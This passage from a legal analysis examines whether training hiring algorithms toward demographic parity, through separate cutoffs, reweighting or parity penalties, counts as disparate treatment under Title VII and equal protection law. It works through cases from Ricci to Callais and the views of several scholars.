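Powell noticed that an employer could also get around the ruling by combining a test with other factors in a single hiring decision, so that only the overall result would count. A model that turns 12 games into one score does something similar. Since 1991, the statute has required challengers to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, unless the parts of the process are, in the words of the U.S. Code, "not capable of separation for analysis". A developer can often remove one game and run the model again, which is impossible with a committee's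 impressions of a candidate. Applicants might therefore be able to challenge a single component of a model, even though each applicant receives only one score.

### Throwing out the results

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The written part counted for 60 percent and the oral part for 40 percent. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the results:

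| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | – |
| | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | – |
| | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. All ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant positions were white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain positions, seven were white and two were Hispanic. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five public meetings, the civil service board split two to two, so the results did not take effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

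The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the city had acted on race, even though it had discarded every score, promoted nobody, and left candidates of every race to compete again. The trial court had accepted the argument that this treated everyone alike. The Supreme Court reasoned that the city wanted to avoid liability for disparate impact, but did so by discarding the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white".

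The Court then had to decide when fear of a disparate impact case could excuse such an action. The firefighters argued that it never could, or at least not unless the employer was actually violating the law. The city and the federal government argued that a good-faith belief was enough. The Court adopted a standard between these positions from constitutional cases, requiring an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

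New Haven's pass rates were enough to start a disparate impact case, but they were far from a strong basis for expecting to lose one. The city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job-related or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. On the first point, the company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them on duty and deliberately surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the work. On the second, the Court considered three alternatives:

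- **Different weights.** Counting the oral exam for 70 percent would have made three Black candidates eligible for the open positions. The city had no evidence that this was an equally valid way to choose officers.
- **Banding.** The city could have rounded scores to whole numbers and treated equal scores as ties, which would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Doing this after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would itself have violated Title VII.
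- **Assessment centers.** Candidates would have shown how they handled typical tasks. The city relied on a few remarks by a consultant who competed with the exam's designer and had not studied the exam closely.

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have asked only whether the city had good cause to believe the exams would fail a test of business necessity, and she thought it did. Only one of the department's 21 captains was Black, and the city had copied the 60/40 split from a two-decade-old union contract without asking whether it identified good officers. Nearby Bridgeport had given more weight to its oral exam, and a witness told the board that minority firefighters had since fared much better there. Ginsburg also objected that the majority's standard came close to making employers prove their own violations before they could correct anything.

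Much of this disagreement is about how to read the city's evidence. It matters more for a developer that Ginsburg agreed with the majority that an employer could not discard a selection method because of a statistical disparity alone. If the employer in the hiring example switched to separate cutoffs knowing only that its model had an impact ratio of 0.5, it would fail either standard.

Better evidence could change this, such as a study showing that the model selects 60 percent of the capable people in A but only 30 percent of those in B. Such a study would cast serious doubt on whether its scores measure ability to do the job, and could help the employer justify dropping the model. The study probably would not justify separate cutoffs, because the Court treated race-based changes to test results as unavailable even as an alternative.

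The timing of a change also matters. The Court said Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test to offer everyone a fair opportunity. It condemned the city's decision to withdraw the results after candidates had relied on the announced rules. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbor to record the study materials and said he studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Applicants who play a few online games have much less invested in a particular scoring method, so this part of the reasoning would apply less strongly to them.

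Justice Scalia took a stricter view of design in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He wrote that an employer who intentionally designed its hiring practices to achieve the same end as a racial quota would surely be discriminating, "just one step up the chain". Scholars disagree about whether building a model is more like designing a fair exam or throwing out an exam's results.

### Sections 703(j) and 703(l)

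The majority in *Ricci* relied partly on two provisions of Title VII. One of them, section 703(j), says that nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give preferential treatment to any group because of an imbalance between its workforce and the community or available labor force. In the hiring example, B supplies 40 percent of the applicants but only 25 percent of the people hired. Under 703(j), the employer can't claim that this gap alone obliged it to favor B. But the provision doesn't forbid every preference, and the Court relied on the word "require" when it approved a voluntary affirmative action plan in 1979.

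Section 703(l), the 1991 provision on job tests, bars employers from adjusting applicants' scores, giving groups different cutoffs or otherwise changing the results because of a characteristic that Title VII covers. Congress was responding to race norming. In the 1980s, many state employment offices converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each racial group, so two people with the same raw score could receive different results.

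Race norming and separate cutoffs for demographic parity are mathematically the same because they select the same people. To select 24 percent of each group, the employer can rank everyone by percentile within their own group and take the top 24 percent, or leave the scores alone and use cutoffs of about 0.66 for one group and 0.56 for the other. If the model's score counts as a test, section 703(l) plainly prohibits the separate cutoffs, even if the employer has good intentions.

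Title VII does not define "test", so lawyers can argue about whether a model's score is one. The Uniform Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), refer to "tests and other selection procedures", which suggests that tests are only one kind of selection procedure. Thirteen years later, Congress used the narrower word "test" in section 703(l). On this reading, a model that scores résumés might be a selection procedure but not a test, because applicants do not answer questions or perform tasks for it.

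*Ricci* suggests a broader reading. When the Court said that banding would violate 703(l), the scores combined a multiple-choice exam with an oral exam, in which panels of three assessors graded answers against checklists. If those scores are test results, a score from 12 games that measure traits such as processing speed very likely is too, and a model's grade for a recorded interview probably is. Résumé scoring is the hardest case. An employer could say that it is only reading applications, but an applicant could reply that a numerical score with a cutoff serves the same purpose as an exam.

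The Court also said that changing the exam weights after the fact "could well have violated" 703(l). The new weights would have applied to every candidate, so the provision may cover some changes that use the same formula for every group. The Court didn't have to settle the question, because the city had no evidence that the new weights were as valid as the original ones.

Even if a court decided that a model's score is not a test, separate cutoffs would still treat applicants differently because of their group, so Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would apply. Another provision from 1991 lets a plaintiff establish a violation by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also contributed. Whether the score counts as a test matters mainly for defenses. An employer might try to defend a preference as part of a voluntary affirmative action plan, but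 703(l), which covers tests, has no exception for such plans.

### Racial balancing in admissions

The decision about universities, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), covered Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both considered an applicant's race among many other factors. Harvard's admissions committee compared the racial makeup of the class with the previous year's, and could give extra attention to applicants from a group whose numbers had dropped. Before making its last cuts, it looked at a list with only four facts about each applicant: race, eligibility for financial aid, whether they were a recruited athlete, and whether they were the child of a graduate.

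Six justices held that both programs violated the Equal Protection Clause. Applying strict scrutiny, they found that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure. They also rejected the claim that race never counted against anyone, because places were limited and a lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent. The programs also had no end date, and the universities proposed to stop considering race only when their classes were diverse enough. The Court called this racial balancing, which it had long considered "patently unconstitutional" because government must treat people as individuals.

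The majority cited as evidence of balancing that Black students made up 10.0 to 11.7 percent of those admitted to each Harvard class from 2009 to 2018. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, replied that the makeup of the applicant pool had hardly changed either. Her argument is stronger on this point, since a stable pool judged by stable criteria would produce stable shares without balancing. The committee's habit of checking the totals and adjusting its attention is much better evidence of balancing. A developer who writes a parity target into a training objective creates more explicit evidence of the same kind.

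Sotomayor argued more broadly that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees racial equality, and that government may consider race to achieve it in a society that has never been colorblind. This is the antisubordination view of discrimination law, and the majority's emphasis on individuals reflects the anticlassification view.

The decision directly affects public institutions such as UNC, which are bound by the Constitution, and private institutions such as Harvard that accept federal money and are therefore subject to Title VI. The Court interpreted Title VI as imposing the same limits as the Constitution. Hiring people does not by itself make a private employer subject to either. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VI and Title VII use nearly the same words, which gives challengers an argument for extending the reasoning to private employment, but the Court did not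 decide that question.

Now suppose A and B are racial groups and a public university uses the model to fill 240 places. Separate cutoffs would be an express racial classification, so the university would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which would be difficult. A court could find a goal such as "a better education for everyone" too vague to measure. Selecting 24 percent of each group would be a measurable goal, but a court would probably call it racial balancing.

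The majority's criticism of racial categories also applies to many fairness targets. The majority observed that the universities would apparently prefer a class with 15 percent of its students from Mexico to one with 10 percent from several Latin American countries, because the first had more Hispanic students. Demographic parity has the same weakness, since any 96 people from B satisfy it equally well. If the groups were men and women, the Constitution would require a somewhat less demanding test than strict scrutiny, but Title VII would treat a public employer's separate cutoffs just as severely.

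### How much harm, and to whom?

Jatonya Muldrow, a St. Louis police sergeant, worked in an intelligence unit until a new commander transferred her and replaced her with a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule, her take-home car and her place on an FBI task force. Lower courts ruled against her because they did not consider the harm significant. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer under Title VII must show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm does not have to be significant.

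All nine justices agreed Muldrow's case could continue, but they disagreed about why. Justice Kavanaugh thought transferring someone because of their sex was enough harm by itself. Justice Alito doubted the new wording would change much in practice.

The woman who scored 0.64 didn't need this ruling, because refusing to hire someone is plainly a serious harm. *Muldrow* matters more when an employer uses a model for smaller decisions about existing staff. If the model assigns shifts by score and sets a higher cutoff for men than for women, a man who ends up working weekends at the same pay now has a much better chance of bringing a claim.

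In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must apply the same standard of proof to majority-group and minority-group plaintiffs under Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sought a promotion that went to a lesbian colleague. The agency then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. She sued under Title VII, which covers discrimination based on sexual orientation. A federal appeals court ruled against her because it required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, and she had not. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". It sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated.

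If A is the majority group, its rejected applicants therefore need no more evidence than applicants from B would. This makes little difference when an employer has openly set separate cutoffs, because the written rule is direct evidence that it treated people differently. *Ames* could help them more when the employer trained a new model to reduce the gap and then scored everyone the same way, because a rejected applicant would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the developer's stated target and the way the scores changed.

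## Is it different treatment if group data is used only in training?

Suppose the employer in the hiring example trains a new model on reweighted examples, or adds a training penalty for the gap between the groups, and the woman from A who scored 0.64 on the first model fails the new one. She can point only to how the employer built the model, whereas with separate cutoffs she could identify the rule that kept her from being hired.

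Some scholars think the legality of using group data should depend on whether it is used only in training. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) cites two who call training-only use the "just right" solution, and notes that several hiring software vendors advertise it. But Kim points out that someone who wanted to keep out Black applicants could use racial data to find close proxies for race, then train a model to reject people who have them. This would plainly be intentional discrimination, even though the finished model would never receive anyone's race.

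A court therefore has to look at what the developer did with group data during training. Bent expects courts to treat a racial constraint on training as disparate treatment that the employer must justify, and Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect much the same for government agencies. Kim replies that many such methods are not discrimination and need no justification. All of them want developers to be able to correct biased models, but they disagree about who should carry the heavy burden of justification. When Kim wrote, no court had ruled on the exact point.

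### The case that it is different treatment

Bent imagines a private employer that tests a hiring model, finds racial gaps and adds a constraint to reduce them. A rejected applicant who sues under Title VII must show intent. A person who adds an instruction about race has that intent, though a computer told only to pick good employees arguably does not. Good intentions were no defense for New Haven in *Ricci*, and Bent thinks a court would treat the employer's constraint the same way.

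The applicant must also show that race made a difference to her outcome. Bent proposes removing the constraint from the program, retraining on the same data and comparing the results. If the applicant is hired without the constraint and rejected with it, the constraint caused her rejection. This test works even when the model never receives her group, unlike a test that changes the group on her record. She would need the program and the data, which the employer holds, so her lawsuit would have to last until a court ordered the employer to hand them over. With them, she would have better evidence than most people turned down by a human manager.

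For public bodies, Ho and Xiang start from *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan had given applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale, and the Supreme Court struck this down. Ho and Xiang argue that most fairness methods amount to a similar adjustment, since any preference inside a model is a number. A developer can't avoid the ruling by saying that race is one factor among hundreds, because Michigan also counted grades, test scores, essays and alumni ties.

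A balanced or benign aim doesn't keep the use of group data from being different treatment either. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected Seattle's use of race as a tiebreaker for places at popular schools. The tiebreaker applied whenever a school strayed more than 10 percentage points from the district's racial balance, in either direction. Similarly, a parity penalty grows with the gap between groups, whichever group is ahead.

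Officials in Michigan and Seattle looked at each applicant's own race when they decided, which a model that uses group data only in training does not do. Ho and Xiang accept that training-only methods look more race-neutral, but they see considerable risk that judges will treat proxies as a stand-in for race. They are predicting how judges will rule more than arguing that the judges would be right.

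They also point out that training-only methods, which look the most lawful, could be the hardest to defend. These methods usually reduce accuracy more than methods that let the model use race as an input, so if a court did demand a justification, the developer would struggle to show that the method was narrowly tailored.

Bent is less sure about the Constitution than about Title VII. Michigan awarded points to individual applicants, whereas a group constraint uses race only in the aggregate, so a court might treat a constraint adopted in advance as race-neutral. He thinks demographic parity is the fairness target most open to challenge, because it looks like a quota.

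### The case that much of it is not

Kim argues that the law has never banned awareness of race. The Census Bureau asks about it, and health departments use racial data to decide where to put vaccine clinics. In *Parents Involved* itself, Justice Kennedy wrote separately that school boards may choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with the racial makeup of neighborhoods in mind. He thought these measures were unlikely to need strict scrutiny because they don't define any individual student by race.

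Employment law has similar cases. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a promotion to a woman after his employer advertised the post nationally to attract a diverse pool. The wider search probably reduced his chances, but a federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified applicants is not a harm the law recognizes.

Kim applies this to the choices developers make in building a model. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and a developer removes the ratings from the training data. The developer acted because of race, and some white applicants will now do worse, but they had no right to a model that gave them an unfair advantage.

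In a real case, a health care algorithm that selected patients for extra help had been trained to predict medical spending. Black patients use less care than white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers showed that a model trained to predict chronic conditions instead was about as accurate and had a much smaller racial gap. Data on race revealed the mistake, but the correction, predicting illness instead of spending, can be described without mentioning race.

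This reasoning does not cover every method. Kim thinks aiming at proportional results for their own sake is probably unlawful. She calls the legal status "quite uncertain" for automated methods, which adjust a model until the gap between groups is small enough. She thinks such a model is easier to defend in court if its designers can give a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data, and harder to defend the more it seems built to produce racial proportions.

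Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) defends using race to make a model more accurate. As Kim summarizes the argument, strict scrutiny should apply to generalizations about a racial group but not to every statement that refers to race. For example, a witness can mention a suspect's race without claiming anything about other people of that race. Kim makes a related argument that if unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones, a model that receives race can give housing less weight for minority defendants without giving anyone a fixed bonus. If a model can lawfully use race this way when it makes decisions, using race only in training to improve accuracy should be easier to defend.

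Hellman's argument is weakest in the line it draws between the two kinds of generalization. "Unstable housing tells us less about minority defendants" sounds much like a claim about a group, and the Supreme Court has been unfriendly to such claims even when they are true. It rejected the pension plan in *Manhart* despite accurate life tables. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), it struck down a higher drinking age for men, though police had arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving and 0.18 percent of young women. The argument has a better chance outside employment, where the 1991 provision on job tests doesn't apply.

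### Is there a first model to compare with?

Bent and Kim agree about causation more than they seem to. Both would compare the applicant's result with what would have happened if the designer had not taken race into account. They disagree about whether this can be known, because Bent thinks a programmer can find out what would have happened by rerunning the training, while Kim thinks the question often has no answer.

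Kim relies on research showing that individual predictions are unstable. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Training the same kind of model on a different random sample can change someone's result, and one study found that removing a single person from the training data changed other people's results with "surprising frequency". So the woman who scored 0.64 may have passed under the first model partly by luck. Kim concludes that no one is entitled to the first version of a model, because designers could just as reasonably have produced another.

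A developer can partly resolve whether the penalty changed an applicant's result by saving the data, settings and random draws, then training once with the penalty and once without it. This comparison is exact but somewhat arbitrary, because with different random draws she might have been rejected even without the penalty. If the developer trains 100 versions each way, and she is selected by 70 without the penalty but only 40 with it, the penalty clearly reduced her chances, even though no one can say which version she would otherwise have faced.

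Kim replies first that reduced odds aren't enough to show different treatment, as *Duffy* held about wider recruiting. But the man in *Duffy* faced more competitors under the same criteria, while a parity penalty changes the criteria themselves to change the group result. Kim also argues that a race-aware method can help some white applicants and hurt others. That is true of individuals, and experiments by Lipton and colleagues showed some members of a group gaining and others losing. But it is a weak defense of parity when there are only 240 jobs, because the average chance for applicants from A still falls from 30 percent to 24 percent.

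The argument from instability is strongest when concern about race shaped a project from the start. No one can find the "real" health care model by deleting a constraint from the algorithm, because predicting spending and predicting illness are different projects. The argument is weakest for the employer in the hiring example, which finished a model, retrained it because of its group totals, and still has the first version on file.

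Title VII also makes the exact counterfactual less important, because the applicant only has to show that race was a motivating factor. If the employer then proves that it would have rejected her anyway, her remedies are limited, but the employer has still violated the law. She must still connect race to her own rejection, but uncertainty about who would have been hired may reduce what the employer owes more often than it defeats her claim.

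### Does it matter when the employer makes the change?

New Haven threw out its exam results after learning who had passed, and scholars disagree about how much of *Ricci* depends on that. According to Bent, *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, warns that the decision could make it legally difficult to correct a discriminatory algorithm after the fact, and favors building fairness in beforehand. On this reading, a developer can revise a model until someone applies it to real people.

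Kim thinks this is too cautious. People whose existing records pass through a model have usually not relied on it the way the firefighters relied on their exam, so she would let an employer change or drop the model for future applicants at any time. Ho and Xiang also read *Ricci* as a case about reliance. They point out that the Court did not object to the exam's designer deliberately surveying extra minority firefighters. The city's decision also had visible victims, as another legal scholar, Richard Primus, emphasizes, while a model that no one has used yet has no victims.

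Bent agrees that an employer may stop using a biased model, but he objects to replacing it with one that has a racial constraint. Dropping a model takes race into account once, whereas the constraint makes race part of the calculation that picks the next employees. Before giving its exam, New Haven could have changed the weights of the written and oral parts for everyone to narrow the racial gap, but it could not have set different weights for each race, no matter how early it announced them.

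In the hiring example, suppose the employer scores this year's 1,000 applicants, tells 240 that they have passed, then retrains the model and withdraws some of the offers. That would be very close to *Ricci*. If the employer instead honors the offers and uses the new model next year, no one loses a result they already had. But next year's applicants from A can still complain of different treatment, on the ground that the employer built the model to select fewer of them.

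Expectations can also outlast a single round of hiring. New Haven would have used its exam results for two years, and Bent infers that the city might not have been free to discard them after filling the first vacancies. An employer that promises to keep applicants' scores on file could have the same problem.

### Is wanting a different group result a forbidden purpose?

A rule that never mentions race or sex is still unconstitutional if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. The leading definition of discriminatory purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law even though legislators knew the preference would keep women out of these jobs. The Court required proof that officials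 chose the policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group.

A public employer that trains toward parity can say that it wants to help group B and accepts the loss to A as a side effect. This defense is hard to make when the number of jobs is fixed, because each place B gains is one that A loses. It is harder still because the training penalty is the distance between the groups' average scores, which shrinks as much when A's average falls by 0.05 as when B's rises by 0.05. Training therefore favors lower scores for A as well as higher scores for B, so lowering A's scores is one of the means the developer has chosen, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone in A.

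Two disputes over selective public schools tested how far *Feeney* protects officials who use neutral rules to change a racial result. One, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, concerned admissions to Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. In 2020 the board dropped the school's admissions tests and reserved places for the top 1.5 percent of students at each public middle school. Staff didn't see applicants' names or race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent.

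The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy 2–1 in 2023. Asian American students still made up a larger share of offers than of applications. The majority refused to use the previous year's results as the baseline because that would turn them into a kind of quota. It also found no intent to harm Asian Americans.

The First Circuit reached a similar result later that year in *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee of Boston*. During the pandemic, Boston suspended the entrance exam for three selective schools and distributed most seats by zip code, ranking the students in each zip code by their grades. White and Asian American students fell from 61 to 49 percent of those admitted, still well above their share of the city's school-age children. The court did not think *Students for Fair Admissions* had changed the law on neutral admissions rules.

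The Supreme Court declined to hear both cases, one in February 2024 and the other in December. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented both times. He wrote that the Fourth Circuit had in effect allowed intentional racial discrimination as long as it was not too severe. In his view, a policy adopted to reduce one race's share harms that race even if its members still do better than others. Declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the decision below, so each ruling binds only the courts in its own region.

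In the hiring example, whether A is disadvantaged depends on the baseline. Under the first model, A got 180 of the 240 jobs, or 75 percent. Under parity it gets 144, or 60 percent, which is its share of the applicants. By the appeals courts' comparison, A has suffered no disadvantage, but by Alito's, it has lost 36 jobs because the employer wanted fewer of its members. Kim would side with the appeals courts, because she argues that the first model's results were never a neutral starting point.

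Alito has the better argument about purpose. If officials act to reduce a group's share, it is hard to see why the group's remaining success should excuse them. His argument doesn't settle whether the two school boards had that purpose, though, and the appeals courts found that they did not. The school officials also picked their criteria by hand. When a developer trains a model with a parity penalty, the optimizer sets the criteria using the recorded race of every past applicant, which leaves much less doubt about the developer's purpose.

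### What *Callais* adds

The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to the training question in April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about voting districts. After the 2020 census, Louisiana adopted a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a new map with two. Voters challenged the new map, and the Court struck it down by six votes to three.

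Louisiana used racial data only when it drew the map, much as a developer might use group data only when training a model. The map then assigned voters to districts by address, regardless of race, and the same lines applied to everyone. Strict scrutiny still applied because the state had shaped a district to make Black residents more than half of the voting-age population, and so "the State's underlying goal was racial." The Court called the state's attempt to comply with the earlier ruling understandable but found the map unconstitutional.

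*Callais* is the strongest authority yet against the view that training-only use is safe because the finished model ignores race. Its value as a precedent for models is limited, because the Court has treated racially drawn districts as a special category since the 1990s and the constitutional rule in the case binds only governments. The opinion also repeats that a state may know how a map will affect racial groups, as long as it draws the lines for another reason, such as party advantage. But a public agency that trains a model to reach a racial percentage looks much closer to doing what Louisiana did.

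*Callais* also bears on the search for fairer models. People who challenge a map under section 2 usually offer alternative maps as evidence, and the Court held that they may not use race as a criterion in drawing those maps. But it observed that computers can now produce millions of maps, so a challenger can easily find one that meets all the state's legitimate goals with "greater racial balance", if one exists. That seems to permit challengers to measure the racial balance of maps that a computer drew without racial data.

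A developer could copy this procedure by training many models without group data and then comparing their gaps. But if it chooses a model because its gap is smaller, it has used race in the final choice, and *Callais* doesn't address whether a government may do that. Bent had already compared a group constraint to a rapid loop in which a computer tries a neutral method, checks it against the four-fifths rule and tries another if it fails. He conceded that the comparison could invite accusations of running a quota.

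Critics of the ruling argue in Just Security that it reduces section 2 to the Constitution's existing ban on purposeful discrimination, although Congress amended the section in 1982 to cover discriminatory results as well.

### A reweighted model and a parity penalty

The competing tests give different answers for the two training methods.

| Test | Reweighted model | Parity penalty |
|---|---|---|
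| Change the group on a new application | Same score | Same score |
| Bent: retrain without the intervention | Set every weight to 1, then compare who is hired | Set λ to zero, then compare who is hired |
| Kim: find a reason besides the group totals | Possible, if past decisions undervalued B | Difficult |
| *Callais*: look for a numerical target | Equal hiring rates in the training data | Equal average scores from the model |

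Reweighting resembles the data corrections that Kim defends, such as collecting extra examples from an underrepresented group, but it also changes how often people in B succeed in the data. Suppose the developer counts every past applicant from B as 1.5 people. The 60 who were hired become 90 and the 340 who weren't become 510, so the model has more evidence about B, but B's hiring rate in the data is still 15 percent. The reweighting formula instead counts B's successful applicants for more than its unsuccessful ones, which raises B's rate to 24 percent.

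Whether the change is defensible depends on whether the original records were wrong. If equal shares of A and B could do the job and past managers overlooked people in B, the employer can say it is correcting a known error. The employer would be wise to have evidence of the error, such as the later performance of people whom managers rated poorly, and to choose weights that match its size. The standard formula produces equal rates whatever the error was. If a larger share of A could do the job, the group totals would be the only reason for the weights.

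A parity penalty is harder to defend because it shrinks the gap in the same way whether the gap came from biased managers, a badly chosen game or a real difference in experience. It also leaves unusually clear evidence, since developers typically train at several values of λ and keep the version they like best. If the records show that the employer raised λ until the impact ratio reached 1, the woman who lost her place could point to a documented target and an earlier version of the model that would have hired her.

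## If it is different treatment, what can justify it?

If a court finds that the woman from A lost her place because of her group, the employer can still try to justify what it did. Nearly all the defenses require the employer to have been correcting an existing imbalance or past discrimination. How much evidence is needed depends on whether the model belongs to a private employer, a government or a lender.

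### Voluntary plans under Title VII

In 1974 Kaiser Aluminum and its union agreed to reserve half the places in a training program at a Louisiana plant for Black workers. Black people made up 39 percent of the local labor force but fewer than 2 percent of the plant's skilled craft workers. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the plan, which was to end once the Black share of the plant's craft workers roughly matched the Black share of the local labor force.

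*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) applied the same reasoning to sex and to a public employer. A California county agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although she had scored 73 in an interview and he had scored 75. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The agency's long-term goal was a workforce that matched the local labor force, but its short-term goal was to place only 3 women in 55 expected openings.

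Under these cases, a plan must address a "manifest imbalance" in traditionally segregated jobs. It must not "unnecessarily trammel" the interests of other workers or absolutely bar their advancement. A plan that sets aside a specific number of positions must be temporary. The employer only has to point to the plan, and the challenger must then prove it invalid. This is much easier for an employer to meet than the "strong basis in evidence" standard that *Ricci* requires.

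To decide which standard applies, Bent relies on a distinction drawn by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. An employer that designs a hiring procedure in advance to open up opportunities may be following an affirmative action plan, while one that throws out results because of their racial makeup falls under *Ricci*. On that reading, an employer that adds a parity penalty before scoring anyone can use the easier test for affirmative action plans.

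There must still be something a court would recognize as a plan. The Supreme Court has never defined "plan", but an unexplained value of λ in a developer's settings would be unlikely to qualify.

### Could a permanent parity penalty qualify?

The first condition concerns the employer's existing workforce, whereas an impact ratio of 0.5 describes how a model treats applicants. An employer could have a badly skewed model and a balanced workforce, or the reverse. A vendor that built the same penalty into models for 50 clients would presumably have to show an imbalance in each client's workforce.

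Bent wants courts to relax this condition. He would let an employer act in advance if the unconstrained model would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate impact case, even if the employer's current workforce is balanced. His best support was a 1979 EEOC regulation that allowed affirmative action based on "potential adverse impact" from practices an employer was only contemplating. The EEOC rescinded it in June 2026, so the argument now rests mainly on a few remarks in Supreme Court opinions.

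The condition about harm to others is easier to meet in hiring. Johnson missed out on a promotion but kept his job, and the Court said he had no firmly rooted expectation of being promoted. The 36 applicants from A who miss out on jobs under parity are in a similar position, and applicants from A still get 144 of the 240 jobs. Bent thinks the answer would change if an employer used a strict parity rule to decide whom to dismiss.

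The time limit causes the most trouble. Bent accepts that it arguably applies to demographic parity, because parity fixes each group's share, and that a plan may be used to attain balance but not to maintain it. Suppose the employer has 1,200 people in the job and 10 percent of them belong to B, compared with 40 percent of qualified people in the area. Each year 240 people leave, in proportion to each group's share, and the employer replaces them using the parity model. B's share of the workforce after *t* years is

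$$0.40-0.30\times 0.8^{t}$$

which comes to 30 percent after five years and 37 percent after ten. By then the imbalance has nearly gone, and so has the legal reason for the penalty. But if the employer sets λ to zero and goes back to the first model, B will get only 25 percent of new jobs and its share of the workforce will start to fall. To hold the share near 40 percent, the employer would have to leave the penalty on, which is maintaining a balance.

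Bent suggests that an employer using such a constraint is attaining a fair result from the hiring process, and that it should keep checking whether the constraint is still needed. This stretches *Johnson*, which was about the makeup of the agency's workforce. A penalty with an end date and a workforce target fits the precedents much better than one that developers build in permanently. It would also give the employer better evidence, because after a few years it could see how people from B whom the first model would have rejected performed. It could then train a new model on those records without any penalty.

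Another appeals court held in *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006) that even a valid affirmative action plan can't excuse different cutoffs on a job test. Bent cites the case but argues that models are not tests, and that an employer with a valid plan could lawfully require a 3.0 grade average from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. He also points to a clause in the 1991 law that preserves affirmative action "in accordance with the law".

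### Governments and their own past discrimination

A public employer also has to satisfy the Constitution, and the leading case is *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. The city was half Black, but minority-owned businesses had received 0.67 percent of its main contracts over five years.

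The Supreme Court struck down Richmond's program. It said the city should have compared the contracts awarded to minority firms with the number of qualified minority contractors, a number the city didn't know, and had never tied the 30 percent figure to any measured injury. The program also covered groups such as Aleuts, though nobody had shown that Richmond had ever discriminated against them. But the Court said that a city with a strong basis in evidence could still correct discrimination that it had committed, or had supported as a "passive participant" by spending public money in a discriminatory market.

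Ho and Xiang think developers should build on the government contracting cases. In university admissions cases, courts penalized any explicit number attached to race, but in contracting cases they asked whether a government had measured the discrimination and sized its remedy to fit. Some programs let minority-owned firms win contracts with somewhat higher bids. When a federal appeals court struck down one such program at the Defense Department, it objected to the quality of the supporting studies.

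Ho and Xiang would tie a model's correction to the discrimination that the same institution caused. In their view, the 20 points that Michigan gave minority applicants would have a factual basis if the university could show that its own past practices, such as favoring the children of graduates, had put those applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. They would also choose the method of correction based on the cause. If computer science electives predict job performance less well for a group that felt unwelcome in those classes, a developer should change the weight on electives instead of lowering the group's cutoff.

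### Measuring the correction

Suppose a city uses a model to choose 240 of 1,000 qualified firms for small contracts. As in the hiring example, 600 firms have owners from A and 400 have owners from B, and the model picks 180 firms from the first group and 60 from the second. The city trained the model on its officials' past ratings of contractors. On average, firms with owners from B score 0.10 lower. The city commissions a study that compares firms of similar experience and price.

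| Part of the gap in average scores | Size |
|---|---|
| Total gap | 0.10 |
| Explained by experience and size of firm | 0.04 |
| Explained by price | 0.02 |
| Remaining between otherwise similar firms | 0.04 |

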